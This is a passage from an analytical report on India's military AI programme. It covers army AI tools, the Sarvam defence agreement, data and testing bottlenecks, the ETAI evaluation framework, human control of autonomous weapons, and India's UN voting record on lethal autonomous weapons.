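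Organiser's *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army* (2025) lists eight army tools for similar work. Saar summarises long reports, Anuvadak translates between Indian languages and Lekhak transcribes speech. The article promises "flawless translation", which no software can guarantee. It also reports a plan to develop India's first military large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, under Ekam.

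These uses are less ambitious than the unmanned tanks Kumar described in 2018, but they may spread faster because every headquarters writes and reads documents, and an officer can check a summary against the original. The army also showed other tools at the summit, including a facial recognition system and one that forecasts landslides, floods and avalanches.

### The proposed centre and the Sarvam agreement

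In April 2026 the ministry was in advanced talks with Sarvam and other private Indian AI start-ups about a ₹300 crore centre of excellence, according to Business Today, which cited an Economic Times report based on unnamed sources. The centre would train AI systems on Indian data, including data on the country's terrain and climate, for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support. Beyond language models, its planners mainly needed to process data on an industrial scale so that commanders could find targets and make decisions faster.

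The proposed budget equals three years of the Project Agency's allocation. Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence* that in May the ministry was still in talks with the Indian AI developers Sarvam and BharatGen about using Indian models.

On 27 October Sarvam announced its five-year memorandum of understanding with the Integrated Defence Staff. Such a memorandum normally sets the terms for later projects without ordering any particular product. Sarvam is to build AI applications and then provide technical support for them, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). A separate Sarvam division, Chanakya, will do the work. The focus areas include decision support, combining data and "target acquisition", with humans overseeing operational decisions.

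IANS's report does not mention a price or the centre of excellence. The agreement may be a first step towards the centre or a substitute for it.

The promise of shared technology may be the most important part. All three services are to have access to the same foundation models, large general-purpose AI models that developers adapt to particular tasks. They will also share software for interpreting maps, images and sensor data, and they hope to apply the lessons of one project to the next. This is close to the common "technology stack" that the 2019 order required the Project Agency to choose, but it could leave the services dependent on one young company. That will depend largely on terms that neither side has made public, such as who owns the adapted models and whether another supplier could take them over.

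### Who is in charge now?

The joint staff has taken a larger role. It signed the Sarvam agreement, has a 2026 policy on military AI, and in November publicised a seminar in Pune on the theme "AI vs AI". Officers of the three services met companies and academics there to discuss subjects from autonomous systems to Indian-built AI, according to IANS's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026). These steps are in line with Hooda's proposal to give the joint staff an AI directorate.

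But not all of the work runs through the joint staff. Under the Sarvam agreement, the joint staff's role is to "facilitate" projects for the services, which suggests each service will still decide what it wants. The army presented Ekam as its own. Its design bureau also signed an AI agreement directly with Bharat Electronics in March 2022, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. The Department of Defence Production still supervises the companies' roadmaps, and it described the Project Agency as an existing body in its 2024–25 report.

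The production department seems to be taking charge of the state-owned companies, while the joint staff coordinates the services and deals with at least one private supplier. This division risks leaving nobody with authority over the whole effort. If Bharat Electronics and Sarvam built incompatible systems for the same job, the 2019 order would make the agency responsible for dealing with it, but the joint staff would have signed one of the agreements.

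### Data and testing, eight years on

The task force had identified data and test facilities as priorities in 2018, and both came up again in July 2026 at a conference on AI and national security in New Delhi. The Centre for Land Warfare Studies, an army-linked think tank, organised it with the technology company Hughes Systique, and the speakers included officials from DRDO, the space agency and Bharat Electronics. Pilania and Anthal (2026) wrote in their summary of the discussions, *CLAWS–Hughes Converse 2026*, that India's main bottleneck in communications and electronic warfare was realistic operational data, testing infrastructure and certification, rather than writing algorithms.

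In electronic warfare, for example, software that identifies radars from their signals needs recordings of many radars, preferably made in the noise and jamming of a real operation. Modern equipment can also change frequency rapidly or transmit signals that nobody has recorded. A start-up cannot collect such data by itself, and the forces may be reluctant to hand over what they have. The speakers wanted the forces to supply operational data, ranges and field trials, and industry to build simulators and artificial data sets to fill the gaps. They also wanted the government to treat industry as a development partner rather than a vendor. Kumar had asked for nearly the same thing at the task force's workshop in 2018.

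Elsewhere in their report, Pilania and Anthal name computing power, and explicitly not data, as India's "binding constraint". The two statements seem to conflict but can both be true. Developing large language models takes huge numbers of chips, while radar-recognition software may need only a few chips but far better recordings. Many of the speakers had a stake in the question because they worked for organisations that would benefit from spending on either computing power or data. Still, DRDO's electronic warfare specialists were on the panel and should know what their own laboratories lack.

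Captain K. S. Vikramaditya, a naval officer, similarly wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare* that India's problem is the lack of a network architecture, data standards and institutions that would let its systems work together. He recommended limited AI projects that would be useful immediately, while the forces built the data and networks for larger ones.

The ministry has made some progress. The armed services have policies and officers for data. In February 2025, Rajnath Singh opened an online Defence Testing Portal to give companies access to government laboratories and firing ranges, with universities and private laboratories joining in stages. The ministry is also setting up test centres in its two defence manufacturing regions, in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Both regions will have centres for drones, and Uttar Pradesh will also have one for communications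 and Tamil Nadu one for electronic warfare, the two fields that raised concern at the conference. Since 2024, the ministry has also had the ETAI framework for assessing AI itself.

This answers part of the complaint about testing. A start-up with a new drone should find it easier to book a range than it would have in 2018. It can test there whether the drone flies, but it needs realistic data to test whether the software recognises a tank under camouflage netting. Speakers at the conference still considered testing a bottleneck 17 months after the portal opened. The task force had asked for access to both test sites and data, and the ministry has made more visible progress on test sites.

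## Safety, human control and autonomous weapons

According to FII News' *Minister sets goals for Task Force*, the ministry's instructions to the task force included mitigating "catastrophic risk" and recommending "arrangements for AI safety", but also developing "intelligent, autonomous robotic systems" and picturing the "transformative weaponry" of the future.

These aims are compatible when the robot is carrying supplies or looking for mines, but they conflict when it is armed. Requiring a person to confirm every target makes the weapon slower and dependent on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Removing that step makes it faster, but then nobody checks whether the software has mistaken a shepherd for an infiltrator.

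The ministry did not define "AI safety", which could mean software that rarely fails, software that an enemy cannot tamper with, or limits on what a machine may decide. It also did not define "catastrophic risk", which is even vaguer. Officials may have meant disasters that AI could cause, such as a false alarm during a nuclear crisis, or disasters that it could help prevent, such as a biological attack.

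### The council's duty

Safety is missing from the seven recommendations that the government made public in 2022, but the Ministry of Defence's 2019 order made the Defence AI Council responsible for reviewing the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI in defence. Officials wrote that they had based the order on the task force's recommendations, so the task force probably gave some advice on safety that is missing from the 2022 list, though officials may have added the duty themselves. Catastrophic risk does not appear in the order. The closest item is the council's duty to deter the misuse of technology, which concerns bad intentions rather than accidents or escalation.

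None of the Project Agency's ten duties mentions safety or ethics. The agency could include safety tests in its technical standards, but the order does not require it to. A developer could therefore meet every milestone for a target-finding system and be paid in full without anyone measuring how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The council would have to catch the problem at one of its two meetings a year. It does not appear to have published any ethical review.

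The order also does not mention autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Reddy is the only task force member known to have written about them at the time. In his July 2018 article, he argued that they could be of "immense benefit" on India's harsh borders, where they might reduce casualties among soldiers. But he also argued that developing and using them could violate international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. He thought India could forgo such weapons and still gain a great deal from AI in surveillance, logistics and the analysis of battlefield data. He also warned that AI in frontline combat could greatly speed up war and raise questions about escalation and nuclear posture. This warning may be the best evidence of what anyone on the task force understood "catastrophic risk" to mean.

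### The ETAI framework

India's first known framework for judging whether a military AI system can be trusted came more than five years after the order. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir V. Kamat, the head of DRDO, launched Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) on 17 October 2024, according to *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025). The table applies ETAI's five principles to software that finds vehicles in drone video. The questions in the table are illustrations and do not come from the framework.

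| Principle | A question an assessor might ask |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Does the software still find vehicles in fog, in snow or under netting? |
| Safety and security | Could an enemy fool it with painted patterns, or tamper with the data it learned from? |
| Transparency | Can an operator find out why it marked an object as a tank? |
| Fairness | Does it misidentify civilian vehicles more often in one region than in another? |
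| Privacy | What happens to pictures of people who were simply passing by? |

Human control is not one of the five headings. Unless the detailed criteria cover it under one of them, a weapon that is accurate, secure and easy to inspect could satisfy all five and still attack without anyone's approval.

Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, describes the framework as structured criteria that apply throughout a system's development. That should mean checking the training data and the design as well as the finished product. She does not specify the assessment steps, the passing score or the assessor. The passing score matters because a 5% error rate may be fine for software that sorts photographs for an analyst but far too high for software that picks targets. The choice of assessor matters too, since DRDO would be judging its own work if it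 applied the framework to systems from its own laboratories.

The framework does not seem to be legally binding. Gowri argues that India's military AI governance lacks "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and relies on each organisation's internal practice, so those who ignore the framework face no consequences. She wants clear rules, which could be set through contracts as well as legislation. The ministry's procurement procedure already has a chapter on projects whose main product is AI. If the ministry made a satisfactory ETAI assessment a condition of payment in those contracts, suppliers would have to take the assessment seriously. Gowri describes both the chapter and the framework but does not report any such link between them.

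It is also unclear how far the work has progressed. The Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, written for the UN Secretary-General in response to a December 2024 General Assembly resolution, described India as still "developing" the framework at least two months after the launch. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN that India "has developed" it. Both statements could be true if the launch covered the principles and guidelines, and applying them took longer.

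Gowri does not credit the council or the task force with any part in the ETAI framework. The council, whose members include the head of DRDO, could have asked for it privately, but public evidence links only DRDO and the Chief of Defence Staff to it.

### The joint services' policy

The Integrated Defence Staff's 2026 policy paper, "Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain", deals with human control more directly. According to a review of the same title by A. Sathwik Raja Bose, a research intern at Security Risks Asia, the policy covers AI in intelligence, logistics, maintenance, cyber defence, training, command and autonomous systems. It raises ethical concerns about autonomous weapons and stresses human oversight, accountability, transparency and compliance with humanitarian norms.

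Bose's review is friendly, which gives its criticisms more weight. Bose found few details on timetables, budgets or ways to measure progress. He also wanted a deeper discussion of what autonomous weapons mean for the law, accountability and the risk of escalation, and more on attacks that trick or manipulate AI software.

Bose does not mention a definition of human oversight, and the phrase can cover very different arrangements. Engineers commonly distinguish three. With a human "in the loop", an armed drone finds a target and waits for an operator to approve the strike. With a human "on the loop", the drone attacks unless the operator stops it. With a human "out of the loop", it attacks by itself. A ministry could describe either of the first two as human oversight. Even the first offers little protection if the operator has three seconds to decide and sees only the software's target identification.

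Indian military thinkers differ on how far automation should go. Gowri recommends keeping people in the loop at first, then moving in stages towards full automation as the forces gain confidence in a system's performance and safety. She is writing about military AI in general, much of which has little to do with weapons. Lieutenant General Shinghal took a firmer line at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, saying that human judgement, moral responsibility and command authority must remain paramount however accurate AI becomes. But he also told the forces to work out which decisions must stay with commanders and which they could delegate to algorithms, according to Business Standard's *Command authority will remain paramount* (2026). A policy that settled this would have to address each decision separately, such as choosing a target, choosing a weapon, timing the attack and calling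 it off.

The joint staff's doctrine directorate lists the task force's unpublished report among the inputs to the *Primer on AI for Armed Forces*, an introductory guide for the services. The joint staff therefore had the report, which makes some influence on the 2026 policy plausible, but by then its drafters could also draw on years of UN debate, foreign policies and India's own experience. Nothing in Bose's review connects the policy to the task force or the council.

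### India's votes at the United Nations

Since 2017, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the group in 2017, before the defence ministry set up its task force, and in 2018, while the task force was meeting in Delhi. There is no public sign that the talks or the task force affected each other.

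The General Assembly took up the issue in 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft resolution before the full assembly does. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | India's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) | Against, in both |
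| 79/62 | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) | Abstained in the General Assembly |
| 80/57 | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) | For, in the First Committee |

The assembly totals come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its records of the 2024 and 2025 resolutions.

In 2023, only Belarus, Mali and Russia joined India in voting against the resolution on autonomous weapons in the full UN General Assembly, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). The resolution did not ban anything. The draft stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on the views of governments, the Red Cross, scientists and others, according to the UN's *First Committee Report 2023*. India probably objected to moving the subject out of Geneva as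 much as to anything in the text. A year later it abstained, along with China, Israel, Ukraine and others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

India voted in favour in 2025, after the resolution's text had moved closer to its position. The resolution called on the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), the government thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and said it "continues to believe" that the Geneva convention is the right forum, because the talks there aim to balance military necessity with humanitarian needs.

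India supported a second resolution in the same committee, on military AI in general, but abstained on two of its paragraphs. In *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), the government wrote that it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict and regards humanitarian law as the law that applies. Humanitarian law lets soldiers kill enemy fighters and allows some harm to civilians if it is not excessive. Human rights law protects life more strictly and gives individuals and their families stronger grounds to demand an investigation. India's view is hard to reconcile with that of the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that human rights protections do not cease in wartime, although humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary.

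India also does not appear to have endorsed the declaration on responsible military AI from the 2026 summit in Spain, part of an international series known as REAIM. An expert commission had advised the organisers that military AI must comply with international law, that people must be responsible for it from design to use, and that AI must never be able to authorise a nuclear strike, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The first two points are close to what India says at the UN. If India stayed out deliberately, it may have done so because the process runs outside the UN, or to avoid further commitments.

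In September 2026, 128 countries in the Geneva group agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus and India takes part, so India presumably accepted the text or at least did not block it.

On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament speaking for India in the First Committee, cited ETAI and said India had co-sponsored the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reported much of what she said about mines and improvised bombs, but no new commitment on autonomous weapons. A month later, at a Security Council debate, India again called for human oversight and respect for international law and national sovereignty, according to News Today's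 *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026).

These are the positions of India's diplomats, not the council. The defence ministry has some part in them, because it held a three-day seminar on autonomous weapons with the foreign ministry in January 2025. The seminar had panels on the legal challenges and on India's own capabilities, and a restricted session on the last day. The programme is in *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025) from MP-IDSA, a think tank that the defence ministry funds.

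### The arguments over a treaty

India's submission to the Secretary-General acknowledged that military AI raises ethical, legal and security problems but supported the view that it could also help forces obey humanitarian law. Software might, for example, check every proposed target against a map of hospitals. This supports giving commanders better tools much more strongly than it supports letting a weapon choose its own targets, since the check works equally well if a person then makes the decision. The submission described human judgement and oversight as "essential".

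The government also argues that existing law is enough to start from, because the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions apply to weapons of every era. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, however, repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument at the Security Council debate in November 2026, and warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Shinghal would answer that a commander remains responsible, which works if the commander could reasonably predict what the weapon would do. When software behaves in a way that neither its user nor its maker expected, responsibility is much less clear, and existing law offers little specific help.

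India has a stronger case when it asks governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same chips and image-recognition software can guide a crop-spraying drone or a weapon, and the submission warned against restricting developing countries' access to them. Supporters of a treaty can reply that a ban on certain weapons need not ban their parts, though arms control does sometimes cover ordinary goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires governments to monitor chemicals that industry uses every day. Instead of opposing a treaty, India could ask for one that explicitly protects civilian technology.

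Military rivalry is another reason, although India mentions it less in its UN statements. Reddy hoped AI would help India keep an edge over Pakistan and perhaps counter China. China abstained in the assembly votes of 2023 and 2024, and if India joined a strict treaty without China, it would give up weapons that its stronger neighbour could keep. Human Rights Watch is more critical, noting that India, China and several others that declined to support the 2023 resolution were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. The Indian ministry's 2022 exhibition had a category for lethal autonomous weapons, though that doesn't prove that any product on show could choose a target unaided. India's investment gives it an interest in avoiding strict rules, in addition to its real concern about China.

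There is also disagreement about how quickly to make any rules and what form they should take. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* defends India's preference for flexible, voluntary commitments that keep people accountable. Talks by consensus keep the major military powers involved, but any one of them can delay the result. Campaigners were still accusing leading countries of stalling when the September text appeared, almost nine years after the group first met. According to Human Rights Watch, more than 100 countries already consider a treaty necessary. They could negotiate one outside these talks, as governments did with the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, but it would probably have much less effect on the countries most likely to build the weapons.

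India can limit its own forces without waiting for a treaty. One conclusion of a closed discussion among officials, experts and companies in March 2024, summarised in Carnegie India's *Charting the Global Dialogue on Military AI* (2024), was that India needed a coherent domestic policy on AI risks to match its positions abroad. ETAI and the joint services' policy have since supplied part of this, but India seems to lack a public rule on who must approve an attack. The United States issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, as Reddy's article pointed out, so a model for national rules already existed when the ministry began to study the recommendations.
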